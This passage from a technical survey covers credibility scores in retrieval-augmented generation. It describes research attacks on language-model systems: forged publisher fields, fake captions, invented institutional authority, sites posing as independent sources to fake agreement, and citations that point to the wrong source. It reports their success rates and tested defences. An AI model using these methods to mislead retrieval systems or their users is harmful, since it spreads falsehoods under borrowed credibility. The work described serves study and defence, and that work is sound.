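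In the ReliableRAG experiments described earlier, Jiang and colleagues also ran several methods with both ideal and estimated scores. Averaging their exact-match results over three models and three question sets shows how much each method depends on the quality of its scores:

| Method | Ideal scores | Estimated scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 31.9% | 24.6% | 7.2 points |
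| ReliableRAG, triples | 43.0% | 30.3% | 12.7 points |
| ReliableRAG, source passages | 42.6% | 24.6% | 18.1 points |

The methods that rely most on the scores lost the most, as the formula predicts. CrAM also lost slightly more than the labelled prompt. But the losses aren't strictly comparable, because ReliableRAG scores triples, which are harder to score than passages. All of these methods still did much better than plain RAG, which averaged 13.1%.

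Other researchers deliberately corrupted credibility data and found small losses. *Generate What You Can Trust* (2026) describes a recommender system trained with credibility labels. Flipping the labels of 15% of the untrustworthy training items lowered the credibility of the system's top five recommendations only from 0.986 to 0.978. The labels used in the test were correct, so this result measures tolerance to errors in training, not in use. *ROZA Graphs* (2026) describes a RAG system that records how useful pieces of evidence were in past answers, judging by whether each answer was right. Flipping 20–30% of those judgments lowered accuracy on 387 questions by about four points, but accuracy still stayed at least three points above plain RAG.

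The errors in both experiments were random, and random errors largely cancel when a system pools many judgments. If 21 ratings of a source are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time when the ratings are independent, but only 70% of the time when the raters all rely on the same article and are therefore right or wrong together. Unintentional errors in credibility scores often share a cause, such as an outdated list or a model's bias towards famous names, so the two experiments probably understate the harm.

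### TrustSwap: changing the labels and nothing else

Su and colleagues directly measured how wrong trust labels affect a fact-checking model. Their test, TrustSwap, has 1,584 claims: 984 real-world claims with web evidence (AVeriTeC), 400 from CONFACT and 200 about scientific abstracts (SciFact). Each piece of evidence has its web domain and a trust label of high, medium, low or unknown. The model returns a verdict ("supports", "refutes" or "not enough information"), a confidence from 0 to 1, and whether it needs to search further.

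The researchers then changed the labels in one of three ways, leaving every text and domain as it was:

- **Swap:** high becomes low and low becomes high.
- **Downshift:** high becomes medium and medium becomes low.
- **Removal:** every label becomes unknown.

These changes resemble a badly wrong rating, a rating one level too low, and a missing rating. The main measure is the share of confident verdicts that changed. A pair of answers counts as confident if the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in at least one of them.

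In 49 of 50 comparisons, models became less confident and requested more evidence when the swap lowered trust, and did the reverse when it raised trust. These responses were sensible, but the swap also changed verdicts. The next table shows the swap's results on AVeriTeC. A reversal is a change between "supports" and "refutes", and the other changes are to or from "not enough information". Veri-R1 is a fact-checking model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning.

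| Model | Verdicts changed | Reversals | Verdicts changed when the prompt states the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 8.9% | 1.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.6% | 22.6% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 25.0% |

The last column comes from a prompt that told the model not to let labels change its verdict, and advised it to ask for more search instead of committing to a verdict when only low-trust sources were available. The first instruction seems to have backfired, but for the trained 4B model, 18.6 of the 20.0 points were changes to or from "not enough information", so the model was partly following the advice to ask for more search.

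Smaller labelling errors did less damage. For the trained 4B model, the swap changed 8.9% of confident verdicts, while removing all the labels changed 7.9% and the downshift changed 4.6%.

The changes also reduced accuracy only slightly. After the swap, the trained 4B model's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 45.2% on true claims, stayed the same on false claims, and rose by about two points on claims without enough evidence. The labels rarely determine the model's answer, so f is small and even reversed labels do limited harm.

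The response may be weaker because the domain stays visible in this design. After a swap, the model sees ice.gov, a US government site, with a low credibility label that conflicts with what it knows about the site. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between items from different websites, uses a cleaner swap. It removes site names from the text, exchanges the web addresses themselves, and shows each item in both positions with each address.

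### What reinforcement learning did to the 8B model

Su and colleagues trained both Qwen models with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts, the right output format and cited evidence. The reward had no term for trust. Training the 8B model increased label-driven changes by 1.9 to 6.8 points across all six combinations of dataset and prompt, and all 30 runs ended with more of these changes than the untrained model. The effect on the 4B model was small and mixed.

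Every training claim with a low-rated source was false, which could teach a model to associate low labels with "refutes". But reversals at 8B fell, and all of the increase in changed verdicts came from changes to or from "not enough information". The trained model answered "not enough information" on 26% of claims, up from 16%. A model that abstains more readily may have more borderline verdicts that a label can change.

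Trust-swap augmentation (see the section on training) shows the model each claim with both its original and its swapped labels. It lowered the rate of changed verdicts at 4B from 8.9% to 7.8%. It also lowered the rate from 7.9% to 6.5% when the labels were removed, a change the training had not included. The reduction under the downshift was too small to distinguish from chance. The model's confidence and search still responded to the labels, so it had not learned to ignore them altogether.

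Adding a reward for giving the same correct verdict on both versions lowered the rate further, to 7.3%, but the model then did worse on the downshift than with augmentation alone. Neither method fixed the hardest cases. Of the 29 claims whose verdict changed in at least four of five ordinary training runs, 23 still changed in every run with augmentation. For the 8B model, the reduction was 0.4 points, too small to detect. Su and colleagues suggest that the lower learning rate they needed for this model may have weakened the training, but they did not test this.

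### Should a label change the answer?

Su and colleagues argue that the evidence should decide the verdict and that credibility labels should affect only confidence and further search. They say the labels come from the system, not the text, and may be wrong or outdated. A model that doubts a source can lower its confidence, so keeping labels from changing the verdict loses no information.

Pan and colleagues instead want the model to follow the most credible passages when retrieved passages contradict one another. The Nobel example supports their approach. If one passage names Röntgen and another names Einstein, a model that knows nothing about the prize has no reason to choose either from the texts alone. It can report low confidence, but that doesn't identify the right name. Further search might, although TrustSwap only recorded the request and never ran the search.

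Su and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably abstain when it has only low-trust sources, especially if it passes those claims to human fact-checkers. They find reversals harder to defend. Most of the trained 4B model's reversals occurred where the swap lowered the ratings of all the high-rated sources together, and Su and colleagues argue that no weighing of the evidence by reliability could explain such a reversal.

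That argument is too strong, for two reasons. First, some of these sets may also contain medium-rated sources. The swap doesn't change their labels, so a medium-rated source can end up outranking one that used to be high. Second, the model also has its own knowledge, which it can weigh against the sources. Suppose it gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, and a source that is right 90% of the time supports the claim. The odds become 9 to 4 in favour. If the source is labelled as right only 60% of the time, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and "refutes" is the better verdict.

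If the text settles 80% of conflicts, and the model gets 95% of those right and guesses between two answers in the other 20%, it will resolve 86% of all conflicts correctly on average.

| Rule | Accuracy if labels are right 80% of the time | Accuracy if labels are right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Labels never change the answer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Labels decide every conflict | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Labels decide only what the text leaves open | 0.92 | 0.84 |

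In this invented example, using credibility labels only to settle unresolved conflicts gains six points over ignoring them when the labels are good and loses two when they are bad. Using the labels to decide everything is worse than ignoring them in both cases. The pattern holds whenever the model's reading of the text is more accurate than the labels and the labels are more accurate than guessing.

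The experiments are consistent with this compromise but don't prove it. In the CONFACT experiments described earlier, adding publisher descriptions to the prompt usually raised scores by a few points on real conflicts. Schuster and colleagues showed that models use sources to choose between equally plausible claims. The rule depends on a model recognising which conflicts the text leaves open, and none of this work tested that ability. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* suggests a test. For each question, researchers would prepare a genuine correction, a plausible false one and a version with too little evidence, and record in advance which source should prevail. They would then count how often the model switches when it should and when it shouldn't.

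## Forged source identities and false authority

The errors in the last section were mostly accidental. Someone who wants a system to give a false answer can also cause such errors deliberately, because many systems identify a passage's author from its text or accompanying data. The table shows five ways to do this in the Nobel example.

| Manipulation | In the Nobel example | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
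| False publisher field | The Einstein passage arrives with a major news agency's name in its metadata | Filters and labels that trust metadata |
| Claimed backing | The text says that a physics institute has confirmed Einstein's prize | Models that judge a passage by its text |
| Look-alike site | The passage comes from the address it states, but the institute there does not exist | Ratings based on how a name sounds |
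| Invented agreement | One person runs three new sites, and each names Einstein | Voting, and reliability estimates based on agreement |
| Misdirected citation | The system answers "Einstein" and cites the genuine Röntgen passage | Readers who look only at the cited source's name |

### False publisher fields

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, attacked systems that forecast events from news. They used 500 questions with known outcomes, such as whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, and 17.4 million news articles from about 10,600 publishers. For each question, the system retrieved 20 articles from the preceding 60 days, and a language model rated their relevance and summarised the highest-rated ones. The model then made five forecasts, and the system took the median. Lu and Zhang used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

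The researchers added false articles written by a language model to their own copy of the collection. In the basic set-up, five articles per question arguing for "yes" raised the average forecast by 0.215 and flipped 74% of "no" forecasts (those below 0.5) to "yes". Five balanced articles on the same topic raised forecasts by 0.036, so the false content accounts for about 0.18 of the increase. A single false article flipped 56%, although 12% flip between two runs with no attack. On the Tether question, the forecast rose from 0.15 to 0.95.

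The publisher's name made no difference. The same articles moved forecasts by 0.215 when their labels named major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure sites and 0.214 with the outlets that appear most often in the collection. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores who published an article. The label may also have got lost on the way, because the forecasting model reads bullet-point summaries, and the prompt for writing them does not ask for the publisher's name. Either way, a false name gained the attacker nothing until something in the system enforced a rule about publishers:

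| Defence | False articles per question | Average shift | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +0.215 | 74% |
| Allow-list, obscure publisher names | 5 | −0.004 | 14% |
| Allow-list, forged names of listed publishers | 5 | +0.213 | 77% |
| Separate forecasts | 1 | +0.028 | 18% |
| Separate forecasts | 5 | +0.132 | 52% |

An allow-list of the 2,000 publishers with the most articles stopped the attack completely, with no loss of accuracy on clean data, until the researchers changed the publisher field to a listed name.

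They did this by relabelling articles in their own copy. Whether an outsider could do the same depends on where the system gets the publisher field. A page can state any publisher, but a crawler can record the domain it fetched the page from. Lu and Zhang already use the time of the crawl as the date, because the dates stated in the articles ran from 1995 to 2029. If the system also took the publisher from the crawl, an attacker would need to get the article onto a listed domain.

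With separate forecasts, the system makes one forecast per article and one with no article, then takes the median. This improved accuracy when there was no attack. One false article can't move the median far, but five false articles can determine it because they produce five of the roughly seven forecasts.

A stricter relevance filter increased the share of false articles. The false articles averaged 5.8 on the six-point relevance scale and the genuine ones 3.4, so the stricter filter removed mostly genuine articles. A second set-up, which kept at most five highly relevant articles, averaged 3.7 false ones, compared with 4.1 out of up to ten in the basic set-up. A builder who filters by both relevance and credibility should therefore not apply a strict relevance cut-off first.

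### False captions on genuine images

People can also change metadata other than publisher names, such as image captions. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, attacked systems that retrieve images with their captions. They left the images unchanged and added one false caption per question, written to match both the question and the image. They tested the attack on 230 questions from one dataset and 2,511 from another, with four retrievers and two answering models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA.

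The model's answer repeated the false caption's content in up to 91% of cases, with a retriever that found the right image for only 15% of questions even without an attack. With the other three retrievers, the rate was 37–53% on the smaller dataset and 52–67% on the larger one. Rewording the question barely helped. Checking whether the caption fits the image did not help, because the false captions fitted about as well as the true ones.

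An image and its caption can have different authors. For example, a news archive may control its photographs while the public writes the captions. A credibility score for the archive would then cover text the archive did not write, so the system should record the origin of each field separately.

### Claims of institutional backing

Some larger systems respond to a source's apparent authority, which gives attackers a reason to invent it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report. They tested two open-source agent frameworks with three models each, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. For 100 tasks, they added documents that supported a false conclusion and were attributed to institutions of high, medium or low authority.

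Across the six open-source combinations, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the institution sounded highly authoritative, compared with 46.2% when it did not. For Gemini Deep Research, the rates were 54% and 8%. Documents that looked like research papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts.

The researchers had kept only documents that five search-enabled models all judged false when asked to check them. The agents therefore probably could have caught many of the falsehoods had they checked. Prompting one framework's agents to verify evidence lowered the adoption rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

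A short, false claim of verification can lead models to abandon correct answers. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave a wrong answer, though no source had been verified. Seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4, gave up 45–88% of their correct trivia answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception.

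Other experiments found the same weakness. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models accepted a wrong arithmetic result more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is". *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. The more expertise a person claimed, the more often their wrong answer misled the models, and the models also became more confident in their mistakes.

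*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that uses one false document per question. The document covers everything the question mentions, claims the backing of a suitable institution and gives a recent date. In tests on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, with five retrieved documents per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 87.0%, 81.5% and 77.8% of outputs respectively, averaged over six models.

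The researchers separately tested the effect of claims of authority alone, using 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. They took genuine documents, replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and produced a second version with claims of authority. They mixed these with correct documents and counted how often the wrong answer appeared.

| Model | Correct documents | Altered document only | With claims of authority |
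|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 37.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 41.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

When three quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o almost never followed a plain altered document, but it followed nearly half of those that claimed authority. The institution's name may not explain the whole difference, since the documents that claimed authority also had a recent date and text that a model had written with the question in mind.

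Two defences that have the model reason about its documents lowered the attack's average success rate over all models and datasets. It fell from 82% to 42% with InstructRAG and to 33% with AstuteRAG, which compares the documents with the model's own knowledge. Neither defence checks whether the institution actually said what the document claims.

### Look-alike sites and invented agreement

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that search the web and make recommendations to users. Each model answered each of 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. The attacks replaced one or three of the top results with pages promoting a particular product or service. The researchers served all pages from a simulated search engine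 and published nothing online.

The table shows how often the answer recommended the promoted item. Each model's figure rests on 44 questions, so 2.3% is a single answer.

| Attack | Average of 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the page | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence in the page | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 18.2% |
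| Search summary that differs from the page | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One page from a seemingly official body | 14.2% | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| An official-looking page, plus two that cite it | 37.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 50.0% | 65.9% |

Across all attacks, the rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks that gave the model instructions mostly failed, while those that presented false claims succeeded much more often. Models are now trained to resist planted instructions, but attacks that invent an institute or a consensus contain no instructions for the model to refuse.

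With Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also varied the number of false pages. These succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single source made no difference, and neither did their position in the results. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeating one table was enough to change models' preferences. Repetition may have had less effect here because genuine results surrounded the copies, whereas Schuster's models saw only two conflicting tables.

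Checking that the publisher field matches the domain would not catch these pages, because the attacker owns the sites. The system needs domain ratings that are not based on the domain's name, and a cautious default for unrated domains.

A warning prompt about source quality and planted content helped only partly, lowering the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

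Resisting false pages can also make a model's answers less useful. In a side test, users asked which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. When three false pages agreed on an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But when the search results were genuine, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible one every time. A test that counts only successful attacks would not measure this loss of usefulness.

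### Wrong answers that cite a trusted source

Users often judge an answer by its citations, so an attacker may want a false answer to cite a respected source. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, tested this kind of attack on six open-weight models with two question sets, using 100 questions for each pairing of model and question set. Each question came with three sources, one controlled by the attacker and two genuine ones that supported the right answer. The attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's answer and cited a chosen genuine source that did not support it.

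With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on one question set, the attack raised how often the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer from 1% to 68%. In 13% of cases, the model both gave that answer and cited the attacker's chosen source. This combined rate ranged from 0% to 64% across models and question sets, and reached 84% for one model when the attacker's text explicitly told it what to cite. The models that cited sources most freely were generally the easiest to exploit, and the one that hardly ever cited anything was almost immune.

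A wrong citation doesn't prove that the attacker's source caused the answer, so Guo removed one source at a time and measured how much the model's probabilities for the answer changed. The attacker's source had the most influence in only five of the 13 cases above, so the rate of proven misdirection was 5%. The cited source had the most influence in seven others.

The usual safeguard is a second model that checks whether the cited source supports the claim. In Guo's test, this check rejected most misdirected citations but also 59% of legitimate ones. Guo also argues that such a check fails in principle because the false text is not in the cited source. That seems too strong, since a lack of support is a good reason to reject a citation. However, the check can't identify the source that caused the error.

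Guo's own defence uses the removal test:

1. Generate the answer with all the sources, then again without each one.
2. Find the source whose removal changes the answer's probabilities most.
3. If the answer cites another source and the gap between the two is above a threshold, delete the most influential source and answer again.

This cut the combined rate from 13% to 7%, but raised a false alarm on 15% of the answers that cited something. An attacker who knew about the defence raised the rate to 21%, which the defence reduced to 12%. The method needs one extra run per source, and it worked badly on models whose ordinary citations often name a source that had little influence on the answer.

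Guo says credibility scores cannot help when the wrongly cited source is itself trusted. But the system needs to discount the attacker's source, not the cited one. Giving the attacker's source a low score should still reduce the number of wrong answers, provided the attacker can't forge the score.

### Where a safe score comes from

To prevent forgery, the operator should attach the score using evidence that the passage's author does not control. For web pages, this could work as follows:

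1. The crawler fetches the page over an encrypted connection, which confirms that it has reached the domain's own server, and stores the domain.
2. A program looks up that exact domain in the operator's table of ratings. A familiar name at the front of a longer address does not count.
3. The retrieval code applies the allow-list or threshold before the model sees anything. If the system uses labels, the code writes them outside the passage.
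4. Any publisher name, seal or claim of verification inside the passage has no effect on the score.

A domain check fails when the text arrives through an aggregator, but a signed feed solves this. The publisher signs each article with a secret key, and the operator checks the signature with a matching public key obtained directly from the publisher. Changing one word of the article invalidates the signature.

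Lu and Zhang recommend verified domains and signed feeds but did not test either. With their allow-list, the attack had no effect as long as the publisher names were truthful, which suggests that verification could block it. The small models did not act on the publisher labels, since the shifts were identical under all three kinds, and this also supports enforcing the rule in code.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) gives more direct evidence from agents that use tools. The attacker sent false warnings to make the agents abandon a task, and each warning carried a tag stating its origin. The agents could check each warning against an official record. The table shows how often they abandoned the task.

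| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful tags | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Forged tags in the text | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| Attacker changes the official record | 100% | 93% | 93% |

Forged tags made little difference because the agents checked the record. When the attacker could change the record, giving up was the correct response to its new contents. The equivalent record in a credibility-aware system is the operator's rating table, so it needs restricted write access and a log of changes.

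### Checking that sources are independent

Verifying domains does not stop one person from running several. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether agreeing sources are independent and tracing chains of citations, but they did not test these defences. Copy-detection methods from truth discovery research need a history of answers to many questions, which new sites lack. The operator of a retrieval system could instead look for shared owners, close registration dates, or reports that all lead back to one page.

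If Lu and Zhang's test of separate forecasts had counted each group as one voter, as BP-TD does, the five false articles would have supplied only one of about three forecasts and would no longer have determined the median.

Such checks will miss a careful attacker, so it is safer to also limit the combined weight of all unrated sources. This limit would reduce the influence of honest new sites too, whose agreement may be real. A system could still show the unrated sources' answer to the user with a note that no rated source confirms it.

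### What verified provenance cannot do

Verifying a passage's source shows where it came from, not whether it is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) makes the same point about signed records attached to images and video. It also notes that some social media sites remove these records during upload, so a missing record is weak evidence of forgery.

Suppose a publisher is right 90% of the time, and a search returns one of its passages along with five false passages forged under its name. A passage chosen at random from these six has a 0.9/6 = 0.15 probability of being right. Removing the forgeries by checking signatures restores this to 0.9, but the publisher's own errors still have valid signatures and high credibility scores.

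A trusted domain can also carry text by people the publisher does not vouch for, such as readers' opinion pieces on Vísir. An attacker who has taken over a real account or bought an old domain with a good record will pass every technical check.

Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that models may treat the label "verified" as a sign that a statement is true, so putting it beside a mistaken report could make a model more likely to repeat the mistake. "Origin confirmed", with a separate credibility level, would more accurately describe a check of the source's origin, although neither wording has been tested for this purpose.

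## Testing a credibility-aware system

A false answer can result from an inaccurate credibility score or from the model failing to use an accurate one, so a test has to vary the passages and the scores separately.

### Questions and passages

The builder needs a few hundred questions with known answers. Some are questions the model can answer without any passages, so a later wrong answer probably comes from the retrieved text. Of 100 starting questions, Yigit-Sert kept 74 for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama-3.1-8B, the ones each model could answer unaided. Asking each question three times and keeping only those the model always gets right is safer, because a model that guessed right once will often get the question wrong later, whatever the passages contain. The others are questions the model can't know the answer to, because the event is too recent or the builder invented it. Credibility scores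 matter most for these, since the model has little else to go on when passages conflict.

Each question then needs true and false passages. Li and colleagues used a model to check both. A true passage had to state or clearly imply the answer, and a false one had to support a different, plausible answer without any wording that marked it as false.

A test can combine two true passages with zero, one, two or four false ones, so that 0%, 33%, 50% or 67% of the passages are false. A fifth mix contains only false passages, so the best outcome is a correct answer from memory or a refusal. Deng and colleagues added false passages to a fixed set of true ones, which keeps the evidence for the right answer the same. Yigit-Sert replaced true passages with false ones, so a drop in accuracy could also come from the missing evidence.

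Deng and colleagues put the false passages straight into the prompt, because planting them in the collection could fill some prompts with false passages and leave others with none. After this controlled test, a builder should also run one with the false passages planted in the collection, to measure how often the retriever returns them.

### Baselines and scores

Tests of a new credibility-aware method should include four baselines: no retrieval, plain RAG, a filter that drops passages with low credibility scores, and credibility labels in the prompt. The last two should use the same scores as the new method. If the new method can't beat them, its added complexity isn't justified.

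The builder then repeats the runs with five kinds of score.

| Scores | How to produce them | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Rate true passages high and false ones low | The best the mechanism can do |
| Estimated | Run the real scoring code on the passages | Performance to expect in use |
| Missing | Mark every passage "unrated", then a random half | The effect of the default score |
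| Swapped | Exchange high and low, as in TrustSwap | The harm a wrong score can do |
| Forged | Give false passages a trusted publisher's name, then run the real scoring code | Whether a forger can raise a score |

If the scoring code reads the publisher from the crawl record, the forged run should match the estimated one.

The ideal and swapped runs also show roughly how often the credibility scores must be right for the method to beat plain RAG. Suppose plain RAG gets 50% of conflict questions right, and the new method gets 70% with ideal scores and 35% with swapped ones. If the scores are right for a share p of the questions and reversed for the rest, the method beats plain RAG when 70p + 35(1 − p) > 50, or when p is above about 43%.

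To limit the number of runs, the builder can test ideal and estimated scores on all five mixes and the other three kinds of scores on only one. With three methods that use scores, plain RAG on every mix, and one run without retrieval, that makes 45 runs, or 13,500 answers for 300 questions.

### What to measure

A test should report accuracy separately for prompts with and without false passages. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) recommends reporting both usefulness and robustness, since a defence can block attacks by sacrificing ordinary performance. *MIRAGE* scored close to plain RAG with clean passages and stayed near that level with polluted ones, while plain RAG often fell below the model's score without retrieval.

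The flip rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly without passages and then got wrong with them. In Yigit-Sert's tests with three passages per question, GPT-4o's flip rate was 37.8% when all three were true, 45.9% when two were false and 56.8% when all three were false, so the false passages account for only 19 points of the 56.8%. The builder should also count flips from wrong to right, which retrieval is supposed to cause.

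A test should count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Yigit-Sert marked an answer wrong if it failed to state the right fact, even when it made no false claim. The study also graded how assertive the wrong answers were, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones, so its average with true passages was at most 0.4. Most of the 28 flips with true passages were therefore probably hedges rather than false statements. The grading prompt in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstain.

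How much abstention is acceptable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose system A gets 60 of 100 conflict questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. System B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and declines 40. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores 0, then A scores 60 − 30c and B scores 55 − 5c, so B is better whenever c is above 0.2.

The cost figures should include model calls, tokens and seconds per question, plus any preparation, such as estimating reliabilities or choosing attention heads.

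A small lead over the baseline may be due to chance. If, on a 500-question test, the new method correctly answers 60 questions that the baseline misses, and misses 40 that the baseline gets right, it leads by 20 questions, or four percentage points. Since the two methods differ on 100 questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √100, or 10 questions, so a lead of 20 is only just convincing.

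### CAG's benchmark

Pan and colleagues built the benchmark for CAG with 3,549 questions from seven question sets in three scenarios. The last column gives the highest exact-match score among their three trained models at the largest share of unhelpful passages tested.

| Scenario | Question set | Questions | Passages | Share unhelpful | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | HotpotQA | 500 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.514 |
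| Open questions | 2WikiMHQA | 500 | 5,000 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.604 |
| Open questions | MuSiQue | 500 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.408 |
| Open questions | ASQA | 948 | 4,740 | Not given | 0.525 |
| Open questions | RGB | 300 | 11,641 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.917 |
| Outdated news | EvolvingTempQA | 321 | 2,247 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.835 |
| Polluted news | NewsPollutedQA | 480 | 2,400 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.613 |

In the five open sets, most unhelpful passages are off topic rather than false, and the labels come from a retriever's match scores. For each question in the outdated-news set, the researchers used Google to collect three relevant articles and four that were irrelevant or out of date. They based the labels on relevance and publication date and checked the answers by hand.

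Only the polluted-news set tests false sources. Its 480 questions come from weekly quizzes by CNN and other news outlets, starting in July 2023. Each question has four options and one genuine supporting article. The researchers picked a wrong option at random, had a language model turn it into a claim, and had GPT-3.5 and Qwen write fake news articles and tweets based on that claim. They then combined the genuine article with one, two or three fakes, making the proportion of false sources 0.5, 0.67 or 0.75.

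| Method | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, plain RAG | 0.392 | 0.283 | 0.204 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, labels | 0.515 | 0.402 | 0.315 |
| CAG-mistral-7B, labels | 0.679 | 0.640 | 0.613 |

The source ratings behind these labels are always correct, because the researchers knew which articles they had commissioned. A forgery always gets a low label, and a genuine article can get one too if it matches the question poorly. The results therefore show how well a model uses accurate ratings, but not how it performs when a rating list trusts the wrong site.

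Anyone comparing a new system should also rerun the published baselines, because LLaMA-2-70B with plain RAG scores 0.430 on polluted news in one of the paper's tables and 0.192 in another, with the same share of false passages. Models from late 2026 have probably seen 2023 news in training, so they may not need the passages to answer. Building the test set the same way from this month's quizzes would fix that.

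### RAMDocs: several right answers

A credibility-aware system can also go wrong by assuming that only one of several conflicting answers can be correct. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built RAMDocs to test this. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. The passages give 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a false year, 1998. A correct output must include both true years and leave out the false one.

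RAMDocs has 500 questions with an average of 2.2 right answers each. One to three passages from a web search support each right answer. Each question also has up to two false passages and up to two irrelevant ones, for an average of 5.53 passages in total. The researchers made each false passage by replacing the right answer in a retrieved passage with another plausible name or value.

The best score was 34.4%, from Llama3.3-70B using the researchers' own method, MADAM-RAG. Plain RAG with the same model scored 32.6%. In MADAM-RAG, a separate copy of the model answers from each passage, the copies revise their answers over up to three rounds, and another model call combines them. A weighted vote that returns only one answer would fail every question with two or more right answers, no matter how accurate its weights were.

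The researchers also took 200 questions with two right answers, each answer supported by one passage, and added one to three false passages. Plain RAG's score fell by 46%. In another test, every passage was true, but one answer had up to three supporting passages and the other had one. Plain RAG's score fell by up to 8%. Methods that give more weight to passages that agree with each other may lose more.

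RAMDocs doesn't include publishers or credibility scores, so a tester has to add them. The best results on the benchmark are from early 2025, and newer models would probably do better. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other recent models on RAMDocs, but it measured how well they found contradictory snippets, so its results can't be compared with the earlier exact-match scores.

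### RAGuard: misleading posts from Reddit

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, used misleading text that people had actually posted. Their benchmark, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, about half of them true according to PolitiFact, and leaves out claims PolitiFact rated "half true". The researchers collected 16,331 Reddit posts through Google searches.

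To label a post, the researchers gave it to GPT-4 with the claim and asked for a verdict. If the verdict was right, the post counted as supporting (16.4% of posts), and if it was wrong, as misleading (11.1%). GPT-4 judged the rest unrelated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed with these labels on a sample (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79 and 0.65, respectively).

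All eight models tested did worse with retrieval than without it. The table shows accuracy for four of them.

| Model | No retrieval | Top five posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The selection of posts explains much of the dramatic result in the last column. A post counts as misleading only if GPT-4 got the claim wrong with it, so a model that behaved exactly like GPT-4 would score zero. GPT-4 might also have got some of those claims wrong without the post, since GPT-4o alone was wrong on a third of the claims. The middle column is better evidence because the system did its own searching there.

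The poor source probably matters more than the difficulty of political claims. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.90 on political claims when it could retrieve matching curated summaries.

RAGuard suits only some credibility methods. Every post in it comes from reddit.com, so a method that rates domains gives them all the same score. A developer could use it to test methods that rate individual posts or accounts.

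### Ratings unrelated to truth

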